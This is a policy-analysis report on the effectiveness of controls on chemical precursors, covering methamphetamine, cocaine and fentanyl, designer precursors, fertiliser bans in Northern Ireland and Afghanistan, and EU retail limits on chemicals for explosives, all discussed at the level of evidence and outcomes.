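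Counts of seized precursors and dismantled laboratories have become a poor guide to the size of the methamphetamine trade. Worldwide, methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024, while the amount of precursors intercepted fell by 85 percent and the number of laboratories dismantled fell by 94 percent (UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*). UNODC attributes this to larger production sites, relocation to countries with weaker controls and a narrower definition of a laboratory.

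US health authorities count methamphetamine deaths within a wider group of stimulants, of which methamphetamine makes up the vast majority. According to the DEA, deaths in this group had risen every year since 2011 and reached 36,251 in 2023. They then fell to 30,023 in the year to October 2024, about 21 percent fewer than in the previous 12 months.

The recent fall in deaths probably has more to do with fentanyl than with methamphetamine. EconoTimes' *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures* (2026) gives provisional totals of 81,313 deaths from all drugs in 2024 and 69,973 in 2025. Deaths that involved synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, fell from 48,913 to 38,084. Deaths without a synthetic opioid therefore fell by less than 2 percent, from about 32,400 to 31,900. If methamphetamine had become much scarcer or safer, they should have fallen further. UNODC's *Methamphetamine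 harm in North America* describes harm in the United States and Canada as stabilising at a high level.

In Mexico, the gains of 2005 to 2008 have long since disappeared. Mendoza's *Crecen estragos por las metanfetaminas en México* (2026) reports that treatment for methamphetamine disorders increased 25-fold between 2015 and 2023. Some of that increase may reflect greater clinic capacity, but Aristegui Noticias' *Informe Mundial sobre las Drogas* (2026) also reports a sevenfold rise in emergency admissions for stimulants other than cocaine, and these admissions depend less on clinic capacity. The UN office sees possible signs that the increase is levelling off.

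### Did the controls buy time or speed up the growth?

Mexico's controls arguably reduced harm for several years. There is good evidence of some reduction, but most of it came from the import limits and the company closure, and little from the ban. The shortage lasted about a year and a half, from early 2007 to the middle or end of 2008. Potency stayed low for longer, at least outside the western states. Deaths were rising again after 2011, so three or four years of lower harm is a reasonable estimate.

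On the other reading, the controls pushed producers into a method that allowed larger and cheaper production. The controls almost certainly caused the change of method, because mixed samples were rare before 2005 and rose sharply alongside the controls. At first the new product was weaker, which put producers at a disadvantage, as Windle and Farrell would expect. That disadvantage seems to have lasted only a few years.

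The change also weakened later controls, because producers no longer depended on a chemical that only a few factories make. The DEA describes the chemicals used to make P2P as less restricted and easier to obtain, and producers adapt whenever governments restrict one. Most of these chemicals come from companies in China, so Mexico and the United States now depend heavily on enforcement there.

It is much less clear that the controls caused the growth in supply. Large laboratories, mostly Mexican, already supplied most American methamphetamine before the controls, and the state pharmacy laws then removed many of their small competitors. Production was also growing elsewhere in the world, where Mexico's ban could have had little influence. Much of the growth would probably have happened anyway, though perhaps later and with a product easier to control.

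Whether a control does more good than harm can depend on a small difference in timing. If a control lowers harm by g a year for n years but brings forward a lasting rise of size R by t years, it prevents g·n of harm and adds R·t, so it does more harm than good when t is greater than g·n/R. Suppose that harm was 100 a year before the controls and would eventually have reached 300 anyway (an invented figure), so that R is 200. A 35 percent reduction for three years would prevent 105 units of harm, and bringing the rise forward by just over six months would cancel that gain. If the reduction lasted seven years, as the survey study suggests, the break-even point would still be only about 15 months. None of the studies can date the growth of an illegal industry that precisely.

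The DEA says American producers could not match larger Mexican production on quantity or quality, which contributed to a steep fall in the number of laboratories seized in the United States. Cheap imports therefore probably prevented many of the fires and burns that the pharmacy rules were meant to stop, but they also made the drug easier to get.

### Evidence that could separate the two

Data on production costs would help most in explaining why the price fell. If P2P methamphetamine was cheaper to make in 2011 than pseudoephedrine methamphetamine had been in 2004, the change of method could explain much of the fall. If it cost about the same, larger laboratories and more competition are better explanations. Financial records seized from traffickers, or wholesale prices inside Mexico, might settle the question. American street prices cannot, because they also include smuggling costs and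 dealers' profits.

Researchers could also compare Mexico with producing countries where ephedrine remained easy to get. If output grew and prices fell just as fast there, the ban probably made little difference to the growth in Mexico. The comparison would need several countries, since they differ in policing, trade routes and local demand.

A third test could compare regions, using data that American agencies already hold. The regional differences in potency suggest that the new method spread unevenly. If P2P drove the growth, prices should have fallen faster, and use and deaths risen faster, where P2P took over first. Fentanyl also reached the regions at different times, so the test would have to look separately at deaths that involved no opioid.

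Researchers running these tests should set the start dates and outcomes in advance, as Giommoni recommends for this line of research. Mexico introduced five measures in 32 months while the United States was changing its own rules, so almost any change in the data falls close enough to some measure to be attributed to it. In a later review, Giommoni and colleagues judged seven studies to be at high risk of bias from such overlapping events.

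## Chemical controls on cocaine and fentanyl production

Cocaine and fentanyl producers also rely on chemicals from lawful industry. Researchers have linked controls on those chemicals to two of the biggest improvements in any American drug market. Cocaine consumption fell by about half after 2006, and fentanyl deaths fell by about half after 2023. If the controls caused these declines, wholesale rules can have larger and longer-lasting effects than the methamphetamine record suggests. Both declines look real, but each has several other possible causes.

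### Two permanganate rules

Cocaine processors use permanganate, an industrial chemical, to remove impurities. The US law that first controlled bulk ephedrine in 1989 also controlled potassium permanganate and some chemicals used to make heroin. In December 2006, the US government extended its controls to sodium permanganate, a direct substitute. *US federal cocaine essential ('precursor') chemical regulation impacts on US cocaine availability* (Cunningham, Callaghan and Liu, 2015) tested both rules and two lesser ones with the kind of time-series model that Cunningham's team had used for methamphetamine. The table also includes the team's results for heroin, as Giommoni and colleagues summarise them. A dash means no significant change.

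| Rule | Price | Purity | Amount seized | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, cocaine | +36% | −4% | −28% | 1–2 years |
| 1989, heroin | +93% | −40% | −27% | 2–5 years |
| 1992, acids for cocaine | – | – | −29% | Not given |
| 1995, a solvent for cocaine | +25% | – | – | Not given |
| 2006, sodium permanganate | +100% | −35% | −22% | No real recovery by April 2011 |

The 1989 results for cocaine are hard to separate from the effects of the crackdown on Colombian traffickers that began that August. The crackdown is a less obvious explanation for the heroin results, because heroin came mainly from Mexico and South-East Asia.

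The 2006 rule stands out because its apparent effects lasted. Cunningham and colleagues found in the national survey that past-year cocaine use fell by 32 percent, or about 1.9 million people, with no apparent recovery by 2014. Past-month use fell by 29 percent. Delcher and colleagues separately found fewer cocaine-related hospital stays among mothers and newborns, with little recovery over seven years.

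It is not clear why the second rule worked so much better than the first. According to Giommoni and colleagues, American production and exports of sodium permanganate surged in the early 2000s. If processors had come to depend on it, the 2006 rule took away their replacement for the chemical they had already lost. But the cocaine supply had recovered by about 1991, a decade before those exports surged. Processors must have found permanganate elsewhere then, and it is not obvious why they could not do so again.

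Jonathan Caulkins, who with Peter Reuter had questioned the team's first methamphetamine study, wrote in a published comment that the 2015 study was either "the most important drug policy paper of this century or it is wrong". He proposed that other researchers repeat the analysis on the same data and also look for effects abroad, because a rule that deprives Colombian laboratories of a chemical should affect cocaine in every country those laboratories supply.

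### What else happened to cocaine after 2006

Estimates by the research organisation RAND put American consumption of pure cocaine at 322 tonnes in 2006, 282 in 2007, 200 in 2008 and 145 in 2010. These are middle estimates with wide ranges (208 to 494 tonnes for 2006), but independent indicators, such as seizures at the border, also fell by about half. Kilmer, who had worked on the RAND estimates, reviews a dozen explanations for the decline in *Uncle Sam's Cocaine Nosedive*, a chapter of LSE IDEAS's *After the Drug Wars* (2016), and finds no consensus on any of them.

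Other sources suggest a smaller price rise than the doubling reported in the permanganate study. RAND estimates that the retail price of a pure gram rose by a little over 40 percent. *Scarcity without Leviathan*, a Cato Institute account of Colombian interdiction, reports that between 2006 and 2009 the price rose from about $135 to $185 for small purchases (37 percent) and from $40 to $68 for larger ones (70 percent).

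The timing of the decline in cocaine use also fits the rule less well than the survey study implies. Cocaine typically reaches American streets 18 to 24 months after farmers grow the coca. Processing happens partway through that period, and processors presumably had some permanganate in stock, so a shortage should have taken months to reach users. Yet the survey shows use falling as soon as the rule began. RAND estimates that the number of people who used cocaine on at least four days a month fell more slowly, by 22 percent over four years. Household surveys miss many of these heavier users, who consume most of the drug.

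The most convincing rival explanations come from Colombia. Its government had relied on spraying coca from the air. According to the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, spraying shrank the crop but did not reduce cocaine production much, because growers adapted. Workers then began pulling up far more of the plants by hand, clearing 6,000 hectares in 2004, more than 30,000 in 2005 and 96,000 in 2008. The total area under coca fell by 29 percent between 2007 and 2008. A permanganate shortage could have contributed to that decline only indirectly, if laboratories bought less coca.

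Colombian forces also destroyed more laboratories and seized more cocaine after it had left the fields, with seizures rising from 127 tonnes in 2006 to 203 in 2009. The economist Daniel Mejía argues that this shift cut the net supply of Colombian cocaine by more than half. Seizures in Central America roughly tripled between 2005 and 2007, though Kilmer warns that several countries may have counted the same shipments.

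*Scarcity without Leviathan* (2020), by Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, compared monthly seizures in Colombia with violence in Mexico and estimated that the cocaine shortage could account for 10 to 14 percent of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009. In their model, scarcity raises the price of cocaine and gives traffickers more to fight over. If the 2006 chemical rule caused the shortage, then by the same reasoning it also contributed to the violence.

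Events in Mexico are a weaker explanation for the shortage itself. President Calderón began a military crackdown on traffickers in late 2006, almost exactly when the permanganate rule started. If the crackdown had made smuggling much harder, other drugs from Mexico should also have become more expensive. But marijuana did not, and most of the rise in heroin prices came before the crackdown. American aid to Mexican police under the Mérida Initiative began only in late 2007.

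Changes in demand cannot explain the first years either, because a loss of interest in cocaine would have lowered its price. The recession cannot have started the fall in consumption, because it began a year later. Brookings suggests that cheaper methamphetamine drew people away from cocaine. That may well be true of later years, but methamphetamine was scarce and expensive in 2007. Demand better explains why use stayed low. As with methamphetamine, cocaine use may not have recovered when the shortage ended, so low use in 2014 does not show that the 2006 rule was still restricting supply.

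Some of the price rise was probably a return to normal. Crack cocaine cost around $200 per pure gram for most of the 1990s, fell to about $135 by 2006 and then climbed back towards $200. In a study that starts at the bottom of such a dip, some of the rebound will look like an effect of any rule that began that month.

The time-series studies used heroin and marijuana as comparisons, and neither changed much. That makes a general shift in drug use or policing an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the Colombian campaigns, which affected only cocaine. Kilmer and other researchers at RAND suggest a "perfect storm" of eradication, seizures, the chemical rule and growing demand outside the United States. The rule probably contributed, but the evidence doesn't justify giving it most of the credit. Cocaine production has since boomed, which would be hard to explain if the permanganate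 rule had been the main constraint on supply. WBHM's *The record-breaking cocaine boom* cites economists who attribute at least part of the earlier decline to enforcement in Colombia.

### Signs of a fentanyl shortage

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, so its producers need chemicals but no crop. Many of these chemicals come from China. When China restricted finished fentanyl and related drugs during the first Trump administration, Mexican groups began making the drug themselves from Chinese precursors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests*.

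American deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) argues that a major disruption in the fentanyl trade explains much of the decline. *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) describes the four kinds of evidence for this argument in detail.

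Purity is the most direct sign of scarcity, because dealers often dilute a scarce drug instead of charging more for it. Fentanyl powder seized by American authorities averaged about 25 percent purity in early 2023 and about 11 percent by the end of 2024. The samples include both street bags and purer wholesale packages, so a change in the mix could distort the average, but pills showed a similar decline.

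*The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, published in Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction, argues that lower purity does not mean a smaller supply, since dealers could be selling just as many bags with less fentanyl in each. The number of bags may not have fallen, but dealers would have had to sell more than twice as many as before for the total amount of fentanyl to stay the same.

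The number of seizures suggests that they did not, since it fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Police may have been looking less hard, but this seems unlikely because fentanyl was a prominent political issue.

The researchers also counted posts about a "drought" in Reddit forums about fentanyl and heroin, and read them to check that they concerned fentanyl. Complaints rose sharply in July 2023. Moderators later banned posts about shortages for a time, and complaints surged again when the ban ended in mid-2024. This is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence, because Reddit users are not typical of people who take fentanyl and the ban makes it impossible to tell how complaints changed between the two surges. It is useful mainly because the first surge came at about the time deaths began to fall, and well before anybody had proposed the theory.

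Canada provides the best clue that the shortage began with the supply of precursors. Canadian traffickers mostly make their own fentanyl from imported chemicals, so trouble among Mexican cartels or at the American border should have had little effect there. Yet opioid deaths in Canada began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. Hospital admissions and ambulance calls for opioid poisoning also fell, and Canadian laboratories found that dealers were replacing fentanyl with related drugs. Canada and the United States have very different drug policies, but the traffickers who supply them buy precursors from the same place.

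### The missing link to China

Chinese government action could plausibly explain the disruption, since the chemicals have a common source in China, but there is little evidence of what the government did around the time the disruption began. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate against suppliers of fentanyl chemicals in November 2023. Deaths had already been falling for months, and purity had peaked early that year. Producers hold stocks, so the disruption probably began even earlier.

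Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the study, suggests that China may have started its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of Brookings doubts this, because relations between the two governments were tense in mid-2023 and Beijing would have wanted to publicise its enforcement. The enforcement figures that China has released don't show whether it started early, because they begin in October 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes the Chinese embassy as saying that the government shut down 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements between then and August 2025. These measures could have prolonged a shortage, but they could not have started one in summer 2023.

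Accounts of the trade are mixed. The DEA reports that some Chinese suppliers have become wary of selling to foreign customers. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told the Inquirer that some companies had left the business after 2023, but that selling controlled chemicals abroad was still "not much trouble".

Vangelov and colleagues write only that the disruption was "possibly tied" to Chinese government actions, and the evidence supports little more than that. The University of Maryland's press release, *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, goes further and calls restrictions on precursors the most likely reason for the shortage. Chinese records of inspections and export refusals from early 2023 could show which account is more accurate, but China is unlikely to publish them.

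### Could deaths have fallen without a shortage?

Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist, points out that deaths fell in some parts of the United States before others, which the study does not explain. A shortage at the source might be expected to affect the whole country at about the same time, although local dealers may hold different stocks. Dasgupta also says that fewer people are starting to use fentanyl and that many existing users have cut back or no longer use it alone. Wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, must also have saved some lives.

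According to a critique from the Cato Institute, the public health researchers Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal see the decline partly as a return to normal after the pandemic. Overdose deaths had grown steadily for decades, and disruption during the pandemic pushed them above that trend. They also suggest that the surge killed many of the people at highest risk, leaving fewer who were likely to die in later years. Both explanations could also apply to Canada, so the Canadian data do not rule them out.

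But a return to trend cannot explain the whole fall. Brookings says overdose deaths double roughly every eight years. If the 2025 total of about 70,000 were on that trend, the 2022 total would have been about 54,000. The recorded total was 107,941. The pandemic would then have to account for half of all overdose deaths in 2022, which is hard to believe. The loss of the most vulnerable users could push deaths below the trend for a while, but would not explain why fentanyl became weaker at the same time.

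A shortage therefore probably contributed to the fall in deaths. By 2025, synthetic-opioid deaths had fallen to about half their peak. Had they stayed at 76,000 a year, about 65,000 more people would have died over 2024 and 2025. If the shortage explains even a quarter of that difference, it saved about 16,000 lives, far more than anyone has credited to a pharmacy rule.

It is less certain that the shortage has lasted. Deaths were still falling in 2025, but the study's purity and seizure data end in 2024, and naloxone or changed habits could keep deaths low even after supply recovered. The researchers told the University of Maryland that the decline had already lasted longer than many experts would have expected, and that weaker federal monitoring makes such changes harder to detect. If purity had returned to 25 percent while deaths stayed low, the case that the shortage was the main cause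 of the decline would be much weaker.

Earlier shortages had mixed results. After Australia's heroin supply collapsed in the early 2000s, opioid overdose deaths fell by 60 percent, according to Petrova. Methamphetamine use then rose, but Petrova's co-author Peter Reuter told Filter that a fair reading would still show substantial benefits. After China imposed controls in 2017 on carfentanil, a much stronger relative of fentanyl, American overdose deaths dipped in 2018 but rose again in 2019.

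Fentanyl producers could buy chemicals from India or elsewhere, or switch to nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids, which laboratories already find more often in toxicology tests. Some nitazenes are more potent than fentanyl, so the switch could raise k, the relative harm of the substitute in the earlier accounting model.

### Designer precursors

Suppliers can also respond to a control by changing the precursor. A *designer precursor* is an unlisted chemical that replaces a listed one. It is usually a close chemical relative of the listed one and has little or no lawful use. Because most controls apply to a list of named chemicals, suppliers can sell the new one openly until the authorities add it. Cocaine processors could avoid the 1989 rule in a similar way by using sodium permanganate, though unlike most designer precursors it was an ordinary industrial product. The US government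 took 17 years to control it.

Controls work much better when authorities list new chemicals quickly. Suppose suppliers need six months to replace a newly listed chemical, and the authorities then need two years to list the replacement (both figures are invented). Producers would be short of the chemical for six months in every 30, or 20 percent of the time. If the authorities took one year, the share would rise to 33 percent. Banning a whole family of related chemicals in advance could raise it further by making each replacement harder to find.

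In November 2026, two European Parliament committees backed draft EU rules on drug precursors by 85 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). The draft would ban designer precursors, with safeguards for legitimate research. Suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals would have to register above certain quantities even if they traded only within the EU, whereas current rules focus on trade with other countries. Online marketplaces would have to check that sellers were authorised before publishing their listings, and could face penalties if they did not.

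A ban on designer precursors should burden lawful buyers very little, since hardly anyone except illicit drug producers wants these chemicals. That is a large advantage over rules on cold tablets, which burden millions of patients. But producers can make the precursors themselves from ordinary industrial chemicals. Banning those chemicals would place a heavy burden on their many lawful buyers, so sellers would have to judge which customers to refuse.

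## Fertiliser bans in Northern Ireland and Afghanistan

Many farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, and armed groups have used it in bombs. Northern Ireland restricted it in 1972 and Afghanistan banned it in 2010, both during insurgencies whose bombers had money, supporters and suppliers across a border.

A group that loses a material may carry out fewer attacks (a low s in the earlier accounting model), carry out as many but do less damage (a low k), or switch to another material and carry on as before (both close to 1). Official records from both conflicts show changes of material fairly well, but they are much less useful for telling whether the bans made attacks rarer or weaker.

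### From gelignite to farm chemicals

The Northern Irish restrictions were a response to an earlier displacement. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule, had mostly relied on gelignite, a commercial explosive. The minister Lord Windlesham told the House of Lords that strict controls in Northern Ireland, and the army's efforts to stop gelignite coming in from the Republic of Ireland, had led the IRA to use substitutes more and more over the previous few months (Hansard, 1972). The two most common, ammonium nitrate and the weedkiller sodium chlorate, made up more than two-thirds of the roughly 20,000 lb of explosives used so far that year.

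In the Commons a week earlier, the junior minister David Howell had put the total at 19,000 lb, or about 850 lb a week. Another member, also quoted in Hansard (1972), cited government figures of 6,000 lb for the six weeks to mid-May, or 1,000 lb a week. So restricting gelignite does not seem to have reduced the total amount of explosives. Weight is a crude measure of harm, though, and the IRA might have used more if gelignite had stayed easy to get.

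Howell took the switch as a sign that the gelignite controls were working, and warned that bombers could switch again once the farm chemicals became scarce. The new order therefore let ministers restrict any substance that seemed likely to be used in a bomb. This avoided the long delays that have helped suppliers of designer precursors, but each new restriction could affect a product that thousands of people bought for lawful reasons.

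From 1 June 1972, making, selling or buying the two chemicals in Northern Ireland required a licence, and from July unlicensed possession was also an offence. Officials checked each applicant with the police and asked whether another product would do. Licensed sellers had to record every buyer. By the time of the Commons debate, the government had sent out 300 application forms and received about 65 back. It also offered to buy farmers' leftover stocks at a price linked to the cost of alternatives. Two Northern Irish MPs said that the main substitute fertiliser cost about £2 a ton more and that farmers needed more of it.

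Almost every speaker supported the order, but almost none expected much from it. John Maginnis, who represented Armagh, compared it to closing time in pubs, which never stopped a man who wanted a drink. Enoch Powell called it "pathetic" and argued that the cause of the violence had to be political, because the same chemicals were on sale in the rest of the United Kingdom, where people did not make bombs with them. That comparison shows that access alone does not produce bombings, but access could still matter. The IRA's move away from gelignite had already shown that supply affected what the bombers used, if not how often they bombed.

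### The gaps around Northern Ireland

Several members asked what would stop the chemicals coming in from the Republic or Great Britain, and Howell conceded that neither had equivalent controls. The Irish Statute Book's *Explosives (Ammonium Nitrate and Sodium Chlorate) Order, 1972* (1972) classed both chemicals, and fertilisers rich in ammonium nitrate, as explosives from 10 August, ten weeks after the northern ban began. This put them under the existing explosives law.

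Fertiliser was harder to control in Great Britain, which had the main manufacturers and a far larger market. Howell said only that the agriculture minister was looking into controls. Two decades later, a minister confirmed that fertilisers with too much ammonium nitrate to be legal in Northern Ireland were still on sale in England (Hansard, 1992).

It is difficult to say what the 1972 restrictions achieved. The Police Service of Northern Ireland describes its statistics as the main official source on security trends throughout the conflict (PSNI, 2025). They count deaths, shootings and bombings, so they can show whether attacks became less frequent. But British troops moved into the "no-go" areas of Belfast and Derry at the end of July 1972, between Northern Ireland's ban and the Republic's. An interrupted time series could hardly separate the effects of three changes made within ten weeks.

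A count of bombings also cannot show whether the bombs became weaker. To judge that, researchers would need forensic records from before and after June 1972 showing what material each bomb contained, whether the bomb failed, and whether it injured the people handling it. The best-documented effect of the controls in Northern Ireland is therefore the switch from gelignite to farm chemicals, which happened before the fertiliser ban.

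### Afghanistan's ban and Pakistan's factories

When Afghan officials announced their ban on ammonium nitrate, they estimated that it was used in more than 80 percent of suicide attacks and roadside car bombings, RFE/RL reported. The ban took effect in January 2010. That November, the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2010) heard that the chemical was still the main explosive ingredient in most bomb attacks.

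The US military's count of "IED events" rose by about 80 percent, from 9,300 in 2009 to 16,800 in 2011, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Terrorist Networks in Pakistan and the Proliferation of IEDs* (2013). The count includes improvised explosive devices (IEDs) that troops find before they explode. The rise does not prove that the ban was useless, because the United States had also sent more troops, which gave insurgents more targets and put more people on the roads looking for bombs. But any benefit from the ban was too small to stop the rise.

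Most of the fertiliser came from two factories in Pakistan, both owned by the Fatima Group. Production was even more concentrated than that of ephedrine, but the supply was still hard to control because the insurgents needed so little. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2012) cites a Pentagon estimate of the amount they needed, which works out at about one ton in 4,000 of the factories' capacity. Even a company that tracked 99.9 percent of its fertiliser to genuine farmers could have lost enough to supply the whole bombing campaign.

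Pakistan banned exports of the fertiliser, but its border with Afghanistan is about 1,500 miles long, and officials inspected only a small share of the trucks at the two main crossings. Long War Journal's *Elite Afghan force destroys insurgent explosives cache* (2011) quoted a Pentagon spokeswoman who described "an unending supply" from Pakistan despite the ban.

Seizures inside Afghanistan could not make up for this. Coalition forces seized about 30 tons of bomb-making chemicals in 2009 and more than 440 tons in 2012. By the Pentagon's estimates, they seized about 1.7 times as much ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2012 as insurgents put into bombs. Some of it was probably on its way to farmers, who also bought from smugglers, so troops must have intercepted a smaller share of the insurgents' own supply than this ratio suggests.

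### The move to another chemical

At a Pentagon conference in 2011, a panel of experts agreed that insurgents could easily replace the fertiliser if it became harder to get. Some insurgents were already using potassium chlorate, which Pakistan imports for its match and textile industries. The table shows each material's approximate share of all homemade bombs, calculated from figures in the GAO audit, the Senate hearing and The Washington Times (2013).

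| | Ammonium nitrate fertiliser | Potassium chlorate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | At least 64% | 13% |
| Late 2012 | About 60% | 23% |
| Mid-2013 | About 38% | About 36% |

Analysts could examine only some of the bombs, so the samples may differ, but the change is too large to dismiss. Fertiliser and potassium chlorate together accounted for roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of bombs throughout. IED events fell by 8 percent in 2012. If the shares are right, there were at least 1,500 fewer fertiliser bombs that year than in 2011 and nearly 1,400 more potassium chlorate bombs, which means potassium chlorate replaced most of the fertiliser.

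The fertiliser ban may not have caused this switch. Afghanistan had also banned imports of potassium chlorate by 2012, so insurgents were replacing one banned chemical with another. The change also became noticeable only in the fertiliser ban's second year. Insurgents may have switched because more fertiliser was being seized, or for reasons unrelated to supply.

The manufacturer restricted sales later. In December 2012, General Michael Barbero, who led the Pentagon's counter-bomb agency, told senators that the Fatima Group had been "less than cooperative". The company was then planning a fertiliser plant in Indiana with $1.3 billion in tax-free bonds. After The Washington Times publicised the connection, Indiana's governor froze support, and the company began to cooperate in about February 2013. It stopped selling the fertiliser in Pakistan's two border provinces, started tracking bags by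 lot number and closed some distributors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops* reports that the company withdrew stock from 228 dealers.

The fertiliser's share of bombs fell sharply between late 2012 and mid-2013, so the company's measures may have worked, at least in keeping its product out of bombs. They cannot have started the switch to potassium chlorate, because its use had already been rising for more than a year. Barbero thought there were also fewer bombs overall, but called the evidence "pretty anecdotal".

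### Were there fewer attacks, or weaker ones?

The Department of Defense's *Report on Progress Toward Security and Stability in Afghanistan* (2013) records a 10 percent fall in IED events and an 8 percent fall in explosions from October 2012 to March 2013, compared with the same months a year earlier. Most of that period came before the company changed its policy, so its sales limits can explain little of the decline.

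Total insurgent attacks did not change, because attacks with guns and other direct fire rose by 8 percent. Some insurgents may have switched from bombs to guns, a tactical displacement that a count of bombs would miss. But Afghan forces were also taking over the fighting, which could have changed the mix of attacks even without a shortage of chemicals. The department partly credited a new border security system for the 14 percent fall in IED attacks in eastern Afghanistan.

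The withdrawal of American troops makes the figures harder to interpret. According to Star Tribune's *As US forces pull back, Afghan insurgents find new openings* (2013), the number of American troops fell from 87,000 to about 60,000 in a year. With fewer patrols, there were fewer targets for buried bombs and fewer chances to find them. Reports from Afghan units could take weeks to reach American analysts, who had once received details within hours.

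Casualties barely changed at first. Bombs killed or wounded more than 1,900 American troops in 2011 (Ramirez, 2012, *Pentagon Warns US Troops Could Face More IEDs During Withdrawal*) and 1,874 in 2012 up to early December, according to the Senate hearing.

The best evidence on whether bombs became less effective comes from declassified military records. Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2017), in *Insurgent Learning*, analysed 94,679 bomb-related events from 2006 to 2014, including 36,681 explosions and 43,420 bombs that troops neutralised. A planted bomb was as likely to explode in 2014 as in 2006. Over the same period, the chance that an explosion would injure or kill its targets stayed about the same for coalition troops and rose slightly for Afghan units. Trebbi (2019), in *Quantitative Approaches to Violence, Small Wars, and Insurgencies*, reports that the share of attacks causing damage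 or casualties stayed at around 23 percent.

These results make it unlikely that the ban left insurgents with much weaker bombs, but the study did not test the ban. The United States was spending about $4 billion a year researching defences against bombs, and Trebbi and colleagues think the bombs would probably have become more effective without that spending. A small benefit from the ban could be hidden in the same way, since insurgents were changing their devices and tactics as well as their materials.

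Some bombs became bigger after the ban, which one would not expect if insurgents were running short of material. Nearly two years into the ban, Army News Service (2011) reported that attacks were at "historic highs" and that the average amount of explosives was rising. In 2013, American officials described some larger and deadlier attacks, which they attributed to insurgents having more time to prepare because there were fewer patrols.

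Organised groups are well placed to make such changes because they can use a new method in hundreds of bombs, whereas someone who acts alone has to learn it for a single attack. Groups can also pass the knowledge on. Trebbi and colleagues note that the IRA shared bomb-making information with armed groups in Colombia, Spain and the Palestinian territories.

### What Afghan farmers lost

About eight in ten Afghans worked in farming or with livestock, and the ban applied to all of them. In *Fertiliser Ban Hits Afghan Farmers* (Safi, 2011), a plum grower in Kapisa province reports a harvest of 70 kilograms, down from 420 before the ban. A wheat farmer harvested 4 tons instead of the usual 11, and a merchant's exports of dried prunes fell by about two-thirds.

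The head of the province's agriculture department denied that the ban had affected output and suggested pests were to blame. A lecturer at an agricultural institute in the next province thought the yellowing leaves and fallen fruit pointed to a lack of nitrogen, which the fertiliser supplies. A few interviews after one harvest cannot rule out bad weather or pests. The losses were probably real, but these percentages can't be generalised to the whole country.

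Some farmers turned to urea, another common fertiliser, but a Pakistani researcher told The Christian Science Monitor that it works poorly on land that depends on rain, as much of the border region does. Ammonium nitrate fertiliser had been cheaper than urea before the ban, but smuggled supplies now cost more than many farmers could pay. An agricultural expert with long experience in Helmand warned that higher costs could push farmers towards opium, which sold at high prices and gave them better credit for fertiliser.

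The Afghan agriculture ministry promised two replacement fertilisers and compensation for proven losses, but its provincial office ruled out paying for the withdrawn product. Northern Ireland had bought farmers' stocks and licensed the farmers who had no alternative. The Afghan government was at war and had little control over much of the countryside, so it could not easily have run such a licensing system. But leaving farmers without a good replacement probably helped smugglers, because they could sell the same product to farmers and bomb-makers.

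Indiana's governor wanted a guarantee that the Fatima Group would permanently stop making the fertiliser that insurgents had misused. With the factories at full capacity, stopping production would have taken about 4,000 tons from farmers for every ton it kept out of a bomb, and insurgents were already using something else.

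## Retail limits on explosives chemicals in Europe and the United States

Unlike insurgents in Afghanistan, attackers in Europe usually have no smugglers, no long border and no chance to try out a new chemical in thousands of bombs. The European Commission's counter-terrorism plan, *ProtectEU* (2026), attributes most recent attacks to lone actors and small cells, and almost a third of terrorist suspects in the EU in 2024 were under 20. Such people generally have to buy chemicals from ordinary shops and websites, so a refusal is more likely to stop them. But bombings of this kind are so rare that it is very hard to tell how often refusals prevent one.

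### How the European rules work

The EU's first retail control on these chemicals, Regulation 98/2013, took effect in September 2014. It divided explosives precursors into two lists. The public could in principle no longer buy chemicals on the first list above a set strength, though professional users still could. Sellers had to report suspicious transactions involving chemicals on either list, and this was the only control on the second.

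Governments could make exceptions to the ban on first-list chemicals by licensing individual buyers, or by letting people buy if they showed identification and the seller recorded the purchase in a register. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) counted 12 countries that banned public sales of every chemical on the list, eight that required licences for all of them, and eight that combined a ban with licences, registers or both. Some governments granted licences unless they had a reason to refuse, while others refused by default.

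The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced these rules from February 2021 and abolished the register. Each supplier must now tell the next one down the chain that the rules apply to a product. The shop must then establish whether the customer is a professional or a member of the public. Professionals must prove their identity, name their trade and explain what the chemical is for. Members of the public cannot have a restricted chemical unless their country issues licences and they hold one. Before granting a licence, officials consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a safer product would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record.

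Finally, European law requires the seller to judge whether a transaction looks suspicious, including when the customer is legally entitled to buy. The seller may refuse a suspicious transaction but must report it within 24 hours, even if the customer has already abandoned the purchase. Online marketplaces have the same duty to report.

Governments seem to have moved towards outright bans since 2018. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists a ban in 16 of the 27 member states and some form of licensing in eight. The entries for the other three do not specify which applies.

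### What changed after 2014

The 2018 assessment found that the amount of restricted chemicals on the market had fallen. National authorities reported that some sellers had withdrawn products, and that in some licensing countries even licence holders struggled to find anything to buy. Some countries also reported a significant drop in police cases involving these chemicals. The main text gives no percentages for these changes and doesn't name the countries. Lawful buyers make up nearly all the customers, so the fall in availability mostly affects them.

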